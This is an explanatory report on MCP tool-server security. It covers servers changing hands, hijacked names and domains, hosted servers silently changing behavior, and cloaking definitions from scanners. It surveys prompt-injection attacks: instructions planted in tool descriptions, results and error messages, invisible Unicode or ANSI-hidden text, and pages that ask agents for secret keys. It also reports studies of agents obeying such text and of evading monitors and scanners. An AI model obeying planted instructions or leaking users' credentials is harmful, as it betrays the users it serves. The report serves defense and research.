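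Someone who buys an MCP server also gets its users and its update channel. But few MCP servers have an audience worth buying. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median server in the official registry had one star on GitHub, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Stars are a crude measure of use, though, and an obscure server may still have access to a company's email.

A client could catch some handovers by checking npm's public list of the accounts allowed to publish a package. The list changes if Alice adds the volunteer's account and removes her own, but not if the buyer takes over her account or her whole company. A signature won't reveal the sale either if the signing key is part of it. Comparing tool definitions can't identify a new owner, but it does show any changes the new owner makes to the text.

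### Stolen publishing accounts

A thief with Alice's npm password can publish a release in her name, and her users' clients will treat it as an ordinary update.

Some developers have given this kind of access away by mistake. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, searched for leaked credentials on mcp.so, a directory where developers can post example configurations for their servers. The site offered a template intended for GitHub's MCP server, with a field for a GitHub access token, and some developers of unrelated servers filled in their real tokens. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied one could have gained write access to the developer's public repositories and put malicious instructions in the tool descriptions there. Li and Gao reported the leak to mcp.so and got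 no reply, but when they repeated the search they found only one token, which had expired.

The Model Context Protocol guide to automated publishing warns that an organization's token for the official registry can publish and overwrite any server under that organization's name. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists a flaw in how the registry software handled the short-lived login tokens that GitHub issues for automated publishing. Every deployment of the software accepted the same tokens, so the operator of a malicious deployment could take one that a publisher had sent there and use it to publish under that publisher's name on another registry.

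If someone steals control of the package instead of buying it, Alice may notice a release she didn't make and warn her users, so a waiting period before installing new versions is useful. Other people can check for tampering by comparing the package with its public source code, because a thief who has only the npm password can't change the GitHub repository to match. If an intruder gets into a hosted server instead, there may be no release to notice, and Alice would have to find the intrusion in her own logs.

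### Abandoned names on GitHub

When someone deletes a GitHub account, others can claim its name after 90 days. The Register's *You can resurrect any deleted GitHub account name* (2018) described this risk after a developer deleted the account that held go-bindata, a tool other programmers had included in their projects.

Renaming an account creates a similar risk. If Alice changes her account name, GitHub forwards visitors from her old address to the new one, so links to her server still work. But anyone can register her old account name and create a repository with the same name as hers. GitHub then stops forwarding, and the old links lead to the stranger's code.

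Li and Gao measured how many MCP servers were exposed to this in mid-2025. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Four of the registries, which together listed 52,539 servers, only link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Li and Gao tested each link, then checked with GitHub whether the account in it still existed. When GitHub redirected a link, they checked the old account name.

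| Registry | Listings at risk | Dead link, account name free | Forwarded link, old account name free |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 209 | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Store | 160 | 5 | 155 |
| MCP Market | 145 | 95 | 50 |
| Pulse MCP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 516 | 212 | 304 |

In total, a stranger might have been able to claim the addresses behind 516 listings, about 1% of those in the four registries. In 139 of the forwarded cases, the registry also listed a server with the same name under the developer's new account, so users could easily pick the outdated entry.

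The true number may be lower. Li and Gao did not register any of the names, and an account can be missing before the 90 days have passed. GitHub also permanently retires some repository addresses, so a new owner of the account name can't recreate them. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of packages for iPhone apps, tested for this by registering free account names and trying to create the old repositories. Li and Gao counted servers that someone could have hijacked, so their figures don't measure how many hijackings took place.

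Later counts confirm that MCP projects often disappear. The directory operator Glama (2025) reported that developers had deleted 325 (about 3%) of its listed repositories within ten months. In August 2026, Kraishan tried to download the code of 17,190 servers in the official registry and found that 2,548 (15%) pointed to repositories that no longer existed or were no longer public. Kraishan didn't check how many of the missing repositories' account names were available to register.

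Most existing users of an abandoned server would be safe for a while. A copy on the user's machine does not change when the GitHub account disappears, and someone who claims the account name does not gain control of the npm package. The users at risk are those whose launch command downloads code directly from GitHub and anyone who reinstalls the server from an old link. The address would be unchanged. If Alice had deleted her account, the download would have failed for at least 90 days before a stranger could claim the name and restore it, but if she had only renamed the account, there might be no interruption.

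GitHub gives every account and repository a permanent number. A stranger who takes over the name can't take over the number, so a client that stored the number at approval could tell that the repository was a different one.

### Expired domains

Clients find a hosted server by its domain name. If Alice stops paying for `example.com`, a stranger can register it, get a valid security certificate and run a different server at the old address. Her users' clients will connect to it without a warning and may send it the access tokens they used for the old server.

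Under the official registry's rules, the new owner of `example.com` can also publish servers whose names begin with `com.example`. If Alice used an email address at that domain for her npm account, the stranger may be able to request a password reset and receive the email. *Supply Chain Insecurity* examined this risk for iPhone packages by checking whether their owners' email domains were for sale.

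Better measurements exist for Maven Central, a repository of Java software that names packages after domains in the same way. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that for 15% of its namespaces, the prefixes under which developers publish, the original owner no longer held the corresponding domain. In 214 of these namespaces, someone had published after the domain was registered again. This doesn't prove an attack. Maven Central checks domain ownership only once, so the original owner can keep publishing after losing the domain.

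The MCP Registry would handle that case better because it checks the domain at every login, so the former owner couldn't log in, but the new owner could. Kraishan's census can't show how many hosted MCP servers have lapsed domains, because it didn't involve contacting any of the servers.

Hosting companies can prevent the problem for addresses they assign. The small MCP server host mctx says in *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period* that it never gives a deleted server's address to another customer, because old clients might still connect to it. Domain registrars, by contrast, sell expired names to anyone.

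A new certificate is a poor warning sign because honest operators replace theirs regularly. The domain's registration date, which is often public, is more useful. If Alice's users approved her server in March but the domain's registration date is the following August, the domain must have lapsed in between. This check misses a domain that Alice sold before it expired.

### What the official registry proves

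The official registry ties each server name to a GitHub account or a domain. To publish under a GitHub name, the publisher logs in to the account. If the name belongs to an organization, the publisher must be one of its owners, according to the Model Context Protocol guide to authentication, whereas previously any member could publish under it.

For a name based on `example.com`, the process goes like this:

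1. Alice creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. She puts the public key in the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries for the domain, or in a file on its website.
3. When she logs in, her publishing program signs a message with the private key. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.
4. If they match, she can publish servers under `com.example`.

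The registry's DNS check proves that the publisher controls the domain at the time of login. A new owner can replace the previous owner's public key with their own and pass the same check, so it doesn't show whether the publisher is the person users originally trusted. The registry also accepts any valid key it finds in the DNS records, so if a company forgets to remove an old key, a former employee who kept the private key may still be able to publish.

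The registry also checks whether a package belongs to the server that lists it. For a container image, it looks inside the image for a label with the server's name. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), the registry accepted the listing anyway when the site storing the image refused to answer because of too many requests, so a publisher could list an image that belonged to someone else. Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed the flaw.

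For hosted servers, the registry doesn't verify that the publisher controls the address. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to remote servers, even a server named `com.example/weather` can point to a different domain. The registry used to require a match, but the project removed that rule in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The change lets developers use outside hosting companies, but it also lets a new owner of the name publish a version that points to any address.

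Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A client that has saved the old address won't follow the move until it reads the registry again. Until then, it may keep contacting the old host, which the developer might let expire.

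Kraishan proposes asking users for consent again whenever the host changes, which would cause far fewer prompts than asking after every edit. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 11.9% of its records changed within 30 days, so a changed record is weak evidence of a new owner. A change of host is rarer and more informative, but users would still have to work out whether the new host was legitimate. If a stranger took over an expired domain, the address would stay the same and users would get no prompt.

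### Transfer, deprecation and removal

An early version of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ* describes stricter ownership rules. The registry would check each domain daily, block publishing if the check failed and attach warnings to existing packages. It would also track GitHub repository IDs to detect transfers. A daily check could have revealed that a domain had lapsed between owners, even if the new owner later passed the check. The current authentication guide describes only a check at login, so the daily checks may never have been implemented.

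A new owner can't alter the versions that Alice has already published. But the registry normally marks the newest version as `latest`, so one new release is enough to reach clients that request `latest`.

Publishers can also label a server as active, deprecated or deleted and add a short message, according to a copy of the registry's code on GitCode. If Alice moves her server to a new name, she can say so in the message, but the registry has no field that clients could use to find the new server automatically. The maintainers left it out partly to avoid the problem of transferring trust from one server to another. Anyone with permission to publish can change the label, so a thief who gets into Alice's account could switch her deprecated server back to active, which also deletes her message.

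Users can report malicious servers to the registry's maintainers, who remove them. The maintainers also remove servers that don't work, but leave those with security flaws. The Model Context Protocol moderation policy says that removal normally just sets the server's label to "deleted", and programs that read the registry can still see its details. Other catalogs may then drop the server. Removal does not disconnect existing users, whose clients already have the package name or address and don't need the registry to start the server.

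## Can a hosted server change its behavior without changing its definitions?

Yes, the operator of a hosted server can replace the program behind a tool at any time without changing the tool's definition. A client can detect the change only if the new program replies differently, and a program can steal data while returning the same replies as before.

Suppose a user approves a hosted mail server in March. It offers one tool for searching the mailbox and this one for sending mail:

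```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

In May, the operator starts saving a copy of every message the server sends. The tool still sends mail and takes the same arguments, so its definition doesn't change. Because the tool list hasn't changed, the MCP specification doesn't call for a list-changed notification. If a client that pins definitions requests the list anyway, it receives the same text as in March. The digest still matches, so the client raises no alarm.

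In the postmark-mcp theft, users could avoid the harmful version by pinning an earlier one, and researchers could read its code. Neither is possible with a hosted server. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool's implementation or behavior is the same as when the user approved it.

Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behavior while keeping its schema identical, then tested six ways of handling updates, including accepting every change, pinning the definition, and three settings of SchemaCaps, their own rule for judging schema changes. The harmful effect occurred under all six because none of them checks anything beyond the published definition. They write in the abstract that such a change "remains out of reach", and they list proving a tool's behavior as an open problem.

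### Harm inside the server and harm through its replies

Some harmful changes happen entirely inside the server, while others work through the text it returns. The client can inspect only that text.

| What the mail server starts to do | What the client receives | Where someone might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a copy of each sent message | The usual confirmation | Nowhere outside the server |
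| Downloads old mail with the user's access token | Nothing | The mail provider's access log |
| Leaves a message out of the search results | A shorter list | A comparison with the mailbox itself |
| Adds an instruction to the search results | The instruction | A check of the results |

The text a tool returns can steer the agent because the model uses it as information for its next step. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from a tool result, but in none of 22 usable trials when the same claim appeared in an earlier assistant message. The task was artificial, but the difference suggests that a false search result can mislead a model that would not accept the same claim elsewhere.

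*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that return correct results for a set number of calls and then begin attacking without changing their tool schemas. Some of the nine variants returned empty lists, reversed facts such as whether an item was in stock, or supplied real data about the wrong company. Others tried to get the agent to reveal secrets. On average, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded, partly because each agent had only one server. An agent that receives a false stock price is unlikely to give the right one if it has no other source.

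Some operators of hosted services do abuse their access to other people's data. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, services that pass requests between agents and language models. Nine routers inserted malicious tool calls into the replies, and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. Routers are not MCP servers, so these rates don't carry over, but the operators of both have similar access to other people's data.

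Behavior can also change for good reasons. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two releases of DBHub, a database server, that published the same relevant definition. Version 0.22.2 changed the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. An operator who returned to the older release, perhaps because of an unrelated fault, would bring the flaw back, and the client would see no change in the relevant definition.

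### How often descriptions and code disagree

A tool's definition can describe its behavior inaccurately even before anything changes. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

Their program, DCIChecker, first gathers the code that belongs to a tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two opposite questions: whether the description and code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model compares both arguments and makes the final decision. Asking only the first question missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and asking only the second produced many false alarms.

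DCIChecker found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. It found at least one mismatched tool in 775 servers (35%). The most common problem, in 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. About a quarter of cases involved undeclared side effects, such as uploading a file or changing its permissions. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for confirmation before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order directly.

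The true rate may be somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. If these error rates hold for all 17,030 tools with descriptions, DCIChecker raised about 76 false alarms and missed about 378 mismatches, so the true rate would be near 13%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the five missed cases.

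Shi and colleagues examined each server at one point in time, so their study can't show how many tools became inconsistent after approval. They also ran none of the code, so their results describe what the programs appear to do when read. Many mismatches probably come from careless or outdated documentation.

The evidence for hosted servers is indirect. Their developers may write descriptions just as carelessly, but DCIChecker can't check them without the code. Even if the operator publishes the source, the machine at the server's address may run different code. Other large studies have the same limitation. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which looked for misuse of file access, excluded remotely hosted services from its measurements. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested live servers on the internet, notes that source code can't show how an operator has configured a server or which access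 rules the server enforces.

### Running the server oneself

A user who runs the mail server on their own machine can read its code and decide when to update it. Totten (2026) makes this case for local servers in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, although his company, Zuplo, sells a gateway for remote ones. The user can also monitor the server while it runs, using a firewall or sandbox that can record the connection if the server starts sending copies of messages to an unfamiliar address.

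Watching a program run can reveal things that automated code analysis misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) analyzed nine deliberately vulnerable servers both ways. Code analysis caught the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which its parser couldn't handle properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven JavaScript ones.

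But a local server often depends on services that the user doesn't control. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) installed 16 published servers at fixed versions and repeated the same calls to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses. Three of them reported the weather, so their responses were supposed to change. A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted until none of its answers matched the original ones, probably because of the online service behind it. The other three changed after the servers were reinstalled at the same version numbers, apparently because the servers rely on a library whose version isn't fixed. The study found no sign of malice, but pinning the servers' versions did not keep the tools' behavior constant.

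In the mail example, running the server locally removes one company from the path between the user and the mail provider, but the provider still handles every message.

### Limiting credentials and data

Limits on access reduce the damage from a change that nobody detects. If the mail server's access token permits only sending, the operator can't use it to download the mailbox. If the agent had a separate account, the server would have no access to the user's private mail. These limits work even if the operator lies about what the server does, because the mail provider enforces them.

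Restricting a server's permissions doesn't protect the data that the tool needs for its job. A server with permission only to send mail still receives every message the agent sends through it, including any contracts, and its operator can keep copies. The user can only decide which messages are too sensitive to send through that server.

Where a limit applies also matters, because restricting the agent doesn't necessarily restrict the server. Zuplo's gateway, for example, holds the credentials for the servers behind it, so the agent never has them and a malicious description can't lead the agent to reveal them. But the gateway attaches the credential to requests it forwards, and the server that receives them may have turned hostile. Similarly, a list of permitted tools stops the agent from calling a deletion tool, but it doesn't stop the server's operator from deleting mail with a token that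 allows it.

### Test calls

A client could record a tool's answers at approval, repeat the same calls later and compare. ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. At approval, it generates up to 512 valid test calls from the tool's input schema and stores the responses.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, it secretly picks some of these calls and repeats them.
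3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and measures how far the new responses differ from the stored ones.
4. If the difference is too large, it refuses the tool.

The number of calls matters when a server alters only some of its answers. If it does so for a fraction *p* of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* random test calls hits an altered answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

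If a server alters one answer in twenty, 32 calls have about an 81% chance of including at least one altered answer, and 64 calls about 96%. An altered answer doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the comparison has to tolerate some natural variation. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, replacements that altered one answer in twenty passed on 14 of 22 local tools, even when the comparison used every stored call. A stricter comparison that they designed after seeing these results did better.

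They also tested ProbeID with an agent working on 16 tasks, using tools that returned false values. The agent received at least one false value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining false values came from two tools whose stored test calls did not trigger the altered behavior, so repeating those calls more often would not have helped. The agent's measured task success was perfect in every condition, so that score alone would not have revealed the false values.

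Test calls would do little to detect a change in the mail tool's behavior. Each test of `send_email` sends a real message unless the operator provides a test mode, which may run different code. A server that saves copies of messages can return the same confirmation as before, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. A server might also recognize the tests and behave well only for them.

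### Monitoring results

A monitor can examine the server's responses to the agent's normal calls instead of making extra calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built one called SHIELD, which learns what a server's responses look like before an attack begins and compares later responses with that pattern. It reduced the average success rate of their attacks from 69.5% to 42.7%, so about three fifths of the attacks that succeeded without SHIELD would still have worked.

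A pattern learned from past results is hard to apply to a mailbox, because new messages arrive every day. A monitor might catch an instruction to forward the user's passwords, but an invoice the server left out looks the same as one that never arrived. The monitor also needs to learn from a period when the server was behaving correctly. If the server was already leaving out messages when monitoring started, the monitor would treat this as normal.

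*MCPShield* (2026) describes a monitor that prompts a model to rate changes in a server's behavior from 1 to 5 and not to treat a change as malicious in itself. Its warning signs include new network connections, file writes and reads of sensitive files. All of these are visible when the server runs on the user's own machine. With a hosted server, the client can see a change in the output or a rise in errors, but it can't see which files the server reads or where it sends them.

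### Proof from secure hardware

Special processors can prove to a client which program a remote machine is running. The technique is called remote attestation, and for the mail server it would go like this:

1. The processor loads the program into a protected area of memory. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, even the machine's operating system can't read or change this area.
2. The processor computes a measurement, which is a digest of the program's initial code and data, and signs it with a key tied to the hardware.
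3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program someone has reviewed.
4. The client ties this proof to its encrypted connection, a step that *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls attested TLS. The operator then can't present the proof from one program and send the user's mail to another.

This is the only one of the five remedies that could reveal the saved copies on a hosted server. If the operator added code to keep them, the measurement would change and the client could refuse to connect.

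The proof identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses that a measurement is useful only if it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and can rebuild into exactly the same program. Every legitimate update produces a new measurement, so someone has to review the new code before clients accept it.

The measurement can miss some changes. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces the main code that a server loads from an outside network after it starts. Since the measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start, it could stay the same unless the program itself checks what it downloads. The mail also has to leave the protected area to reach its recipients. *TEE Anchor* addresses physical attacks on the hardware, which matter here because the operator may own the machine.

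### What Metere's attested admission covers

The similarly named *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) instead has a server publish a short signed document stating its identity, its publisher, a version label and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the agent can call a tool, the client checks that a signer it trusts has approved the server for that level of sensitivity. The client also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server and logs its decisions. In Metere's example, an agent can search Gmail and draft messages, but if it tries to delete everything, the client blocks the request before it reaches the network.

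The document contains no measurement of the running program. The version label is only text, so the operator can change the code and keep publishing the same document with a valid signature. Metere explicitly does not protect against an approved server that misbehaves within its permitted tools, and it leaves detecting later changes to a separate monitoring system. The mail server that began saving copies in May would pass every check, because its identity, its signature and the name `send_email` have not changed since March.

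## Can a server show scanners one definition and users another?

Yes, a hosted server can vary its reply to each `tools/list` request, and a client can't see what other clients received. Suppose a security company scans a weather server every day and always gets a harmless definition of `weather_current`, while employees of one business get the same definition with an added instruction to put their recent emails in the location field. The scan result is correct for the definition the scanner received, but it doesn't protect those employees.

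Cloaking means showing a reviewer or scanner something different from what the targeted user or model receives. A server can also deceive a human reviewer while sending everyone the same text, if the reviewer's screen doesn't show everything the model reads.

### How a server recognizes the requester

| Clue | What it can reveal | How a scanner could blend in |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The account behind the request, and often the company | Use a real customer's account |
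| Network address | Whether the request comes from an office, a home or a data center | Connect from where the users are |
| Timing and history | Whether the requester is new, and whether it ever calls a tool | Use the server normally for some time |
| Client name | Which product and version claims to be asking | Send a popular client's name |

Credentials are the most precise clue, because an operator can use them to pick out a single customer. Network addresses take more work to use. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), a study of deceptive websites, describes scammers who keep lists of addresses belonging to search engines and security companies. It describes this as more effective than simpler methods.

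The client name requires almost no work. Since July 2026, clients SHOULD send their name and version with every request, in a field like this one from the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026):

```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
  "name": "my-app",
  "version": "1.0"
}
```

Legitimate servers also use the names that clients send. Glama's *client_info.py*, for example, has a table that identifies Claude's various applications by these names. A malicious server could use the same kind of table to choose which definition to show.

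MCP doesn't verify the name a client sends, so a scanner can send a false one, but some scanners don't imitate a real client. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, describes automated probes that search for MCP servers. The example it reproduces sends the name "client" and the version "0", which hardly any real user's client would send.

A requester that hides its name may still be identifiable by its behavior. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, cites earlier work that identified the model behind an application from its answers to specially written questions. The method was over 95% accurate across 42 model versions. A tool server normally sees only the arguments of an agent's calls, which may reveal less.

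### Legitimate differences between tool lists

A difference between two users' lists doesn't prove cloaking, because the MCP specification lets servers vary the list by authorization. Kindo's *MCP API scoping* describes a legitimate server that connects agents to many of a company's other services and varies its tool list according to what the user's access key can reach. Some accounts get more than 1,000 tools, and users can request a shorter list to save space in the model's context. A scanner that treated every difference as an attack would raise false alarms for most of Kindo's customers.

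Comparing only the tools that appear in both lists would be more useful. Permissions explain why one user has a payment tool and another doesn't, but rarely why two users get different descriptions of `weather_current`. Definitions of the same tool can still differ for innocent reasons, such as when a server translates its descriptions or lists the user's own projects as the permitted values of an argument. This comparison would also miss an extra tool that an attacker gives to one account, since that looks the same as an ordinary permission.

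The `cacheScope` field can sometimes help detect servers that show scanners and users different definitions. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, `public` is appropriate for tool lists that are identical for all users, and `private` for lists that vary. If a server marks its list `public` but keeps sending two users different text, either the label is wrong or the text shouldn't differ. But a malicious server can choose `private`, which wouldn't look suspicious because it is the default in the project's Python code.

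### Cloaked tool servers

There is little direct evidence of tool servers that show different definitions to different requesters. The closest known case is productivity-suite, a malicious server that changed its definitions after three calls. Because it counted each client's calls separately, a scanner that only requested the tool list would have received harmless text, while a user who had made three calls would have received the malicious version.

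Cloaking could also be more common than the evidence suggests, because the usual tests would miss it. The scanner used for *Exposed by Design* looks for rug pulls by requesting a server's tool list twice, with a 30-second wait or a tool call in between. It reports a problem if a tool's name or input schema has changed without a list-changed notification. Both requests come from the same scanner, so a server that recognizes it can return the harmless list both times. The scanner also doesn't compare descriptions, so it would miss many rug pulls that don't involve cloaking.

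Attackers may not have needed to show scanners a different definition. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan flagged four of 120 malicious servers generated for the study. Mcp-scan concentrates on tool descriptions, and most of the servers were malicious in ways it wasn't designed to find, so they could have passed without hiding anything from it.

### Cloaked web pages

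Research on websites provides better evidence that cloaking works against AI agents. Websites have long shown search engines one page and visitors another to improve their rankings. In October 2025, the security company SPLX described a version aimed at AI products, including ChatGPT and Perplexity. The site needed only a trivial check of the user agent, the text a browser or crawler uses to identify itself (The Hacker News, 2025). MCP's client name serves the same purpose.

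In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), of the software company JFrog, tested a cloaked page on the coding agent Cursor. Zychlinski built an internal website that showed programming documentation to human visitors. When the site detected an agent, it instead displayed a request to log in with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski ran Cursor on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three.

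The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and all three models are more than a year old. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against current models.

Nobody knows how many websites do this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The study acknowledges that a site could have sent the archive's crawler a harmless page and AI agents a malicious one.

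Unlike a cloaked website, which has to distinguish software from people, a tool server has to distinguish between two programs, a scanner and an agent's client. But many users of hosted servers log in, which gives the operator better information about them than most website operators have about their visitors.

### Scanning from the user's own connection

A scanner can get around cloaking if it looks like a likely victim. To achieve this, Zychlinski suggests crawlers that vary their network address and browser identity. Hiding the scanner's identity isn't enough, because the site in Zychlinski's design is set up to recognize victims rather than scanners, and it serves the harmless page to every visitor it can't identify.

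A scanner on the victim's own computer can use the victim's network address and access token. The server may still recognize a scanner that sends its own name, or one that requests the tool list and never calls a tool. The scanner also needs the token, so one more program could leak it.

The client can avoid these problems by checking the tool list it has just received, before the model reads it. There is then no separate scan for the server to treat differently. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype that works roughly this way for local servers. It sits between the client and the server, examines each changed tool and can hide it from the model until the user decides. On a small test machine, it added about a millisecond to each list request, although deciding about a changed schema took longer.

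A check on one machine cannot show what definitions other users received. If an attacker sends the victim the malicious definition from the first day, the check has no earlier harmless version to compare it with and must recognize the text itself as dangerous.

### Comparing digests among users

Clients could find such differences by pooling what they receive. For the weather server, this might work as follows:

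1. Each client computes a digest of the definition of `weather_current`.
2. It sends the digest to a shared service, along with the server's address and the tool's name.
3. The service counts how many clients reported each digest.
4. If a client's digest is rare, the service warns the user before the agent calls the tool.

*The Chameleon Attack* (2020) describes systems that use a similar method on websites, requesting the same page under several browser identities and looking for differences. Digests from real users would be better because the sample would include actual targets. A victim who takes part could get a warning even if the attacker has targeted nobody else.

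Suppose 5,000 clients report a digest and all of them match except 40, which belong to one company. This could be an attack, but the operator might also be testing an update with one customer, or the company's gateway might be using a stored copy of an older list. In the last two cases, the difference should disappear within days. If it lasts, someone has to read both versions.

The method works only if a server has enough users to compare, and many obscure servers may not. An attacker could also give each user a slightly different harmless wording, so that no digest is common, or run many fake clients that report the malicious digest so that it looks normal.

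Privacy is another obstacle. The reports would reveal which tool servers a company uses, and the company might not want to share the text of its internal tools when a difference needs investigation.

### A public log of definitions

A transparency log is a public record whose entries can be added but not changed or removed. The best-known logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Shen and colleagues note that MCP has no such record of tool changes and recommend keeping one. Ameur and colleagues also name a transparency log as the remedy for a server that sends different definitions to different clients, a problem their own system doesn't address.

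With a log, the operator of the weather server would submit each definition before using it. The log would return a signed proof that it had recorded the definition, and the server would send the proof with its tool list. A client would refuse any definition without a valid proof.

The operator could still send two versions of `weather_current` to different users, but both would have to be in the log, where a researcher could find the malicious one without posing as a victim. The log would also keep the malicious version after the operator restored the harmless one, so investigators could see what the server had published.

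This only works if everyone sees the same log. If its operator cooperated with the attacker, the victim could get a valid-looking proof from a second, secret log. Outside monitors and clients therefore have to compare signed summaries of the log periodically. The signed record in Ameur and colleagues' prototype can reveal that someone has altered or shortened the record on one machine, but it doesn't solve this problem because it contains only what that machine received.

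A public log would suit public servers with one definition per tool. It would work poorly for servers like Kindo's if definitions contained details of each customer's account, because the log would expose them. The log could store digests instead of text, but then researchers couldn't read the definitions. Someone also has to read the entries soon after they appear, or a victim's client will accept a malicious definition because it is in the log.

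### Text missing from the approval screen

These comparisons don't help if every user and scanner receives the same text and the problem is how the screen displays it. Rashidi studied this problem in July 2026 with a malicious test server, a client written for the experiment and eight attack techniques.

For each technique, Rashidi checked whether the attacker's text reached the data that a client would pass to a model, then tested two simple defenses on the text. The first was a filter that flagged the text if it contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a word for a password. The second simulated a human reviewer by removing characters that a normal screen doesn't display and checking whether the attacker's text remained.

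| Technique | Caught by the keyword filter | Visible in the simulated approval view |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a tool's description | Yes | Yes |
| An instruction in one tool's description about using another tool | Yes | Yes |
| An instruction in invisible characters | No | No |
| A request for secrets in the description of an argument | No | Yes |
| A dangerous default value for an argument | No | Yes |
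| A tool with the same name as a trusted one | No | Yes |
| A false instruction in an error message | Yes | Yes |
| A description that changes after approval | Yes | Yes |

All eight reached the data meant for the model, and only the invisible characters got past both defenses. These characters were created to mark the language of a text and are part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. According to Rashidi, common programs don't display them, so the reviewer sees a short, harmless description. The model receives the hidden characters as well.

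The "visible" results probably overstate what users would see in real clients, because the simulated reviewer had the full text of every field and most users don't. If a client leaves out the input schema, the user wouldn't see the request for secrets or the dangerous default value. An error message arrives only after a call, so no approval dialog could have shown it.

Rashidi also reports that none of the eight techniques triggered a new request for the user's approval. Only one of them changed a definition after approval, so only that one tests the effect of having no rule on re-approval. Rashidi repeated the experiment with three libraries for building servers and got the same results, although two of them come from the same development kit. Rashidi counts 32 matching outcomes, but eight techniques tested with three libraries give 24.

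The study included no finished client and no model, so it doesn't show whether a model would understand or obey the invisible instruction. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) provides some evidence from a real product. It found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter control codes, which programs use to set colors or move the cursor in a text window. An attacker could use them to hide part of a tool description from the user while the model still received it. That version is from early 2025, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

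### Displaying the exact text

Rashidi recommends that approval screens show everything the model will receive. If a character has no visible form, the client should display a placeholder or reject the definition. Web browsers already display an empty box for characters missing from their fonts. A similar placeholder would be easy to add and would have exposed the invisible instruction in the experiment.

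Rashidi also wants clients to store a digest of the approved definition and ask for approval again when the definition changes. The two measures depend on each other. If an update adds only invisible characters, the digest changes, but the old and new descriptions look identical on an ordinary screen, so the user would probably take the new prompt for a false alarm and accept it. A client with a faithful display but no digest would never show the user the new text.

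The client also has to pass the model the same stored copy that it showed the user. If the client requests the tool list again after the user clicks "allow", the server can send different definitions.

Displaying the exact text of tool definitions works best when a server has a few short ones. A user who connects to a server with 1,000 tools won't read them all, so an instruction in ordinary text halfway down the list is nearly as well hidden as one in invisible characters.

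## How often do tool definitions change for good reasons?

Tool definitions change often, and nearly always for ordinary reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools the servers first offered had changed, and developers had withdrawn another 22.1%.

Liu and colleagues did not sort these changes by motive, but other evidence suggests that few were malicious. Researchers have found only one live server, productivity-suite, that swaps its definitions to attack users. In August 2026, Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool definitions from public source code and found no openly malicious instructions in them. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. A hosted server may also run different code from what its developer publishes. Even so, if a client warned about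 every change, almost all of its warnings would be false alarms.

### The case for lists that change

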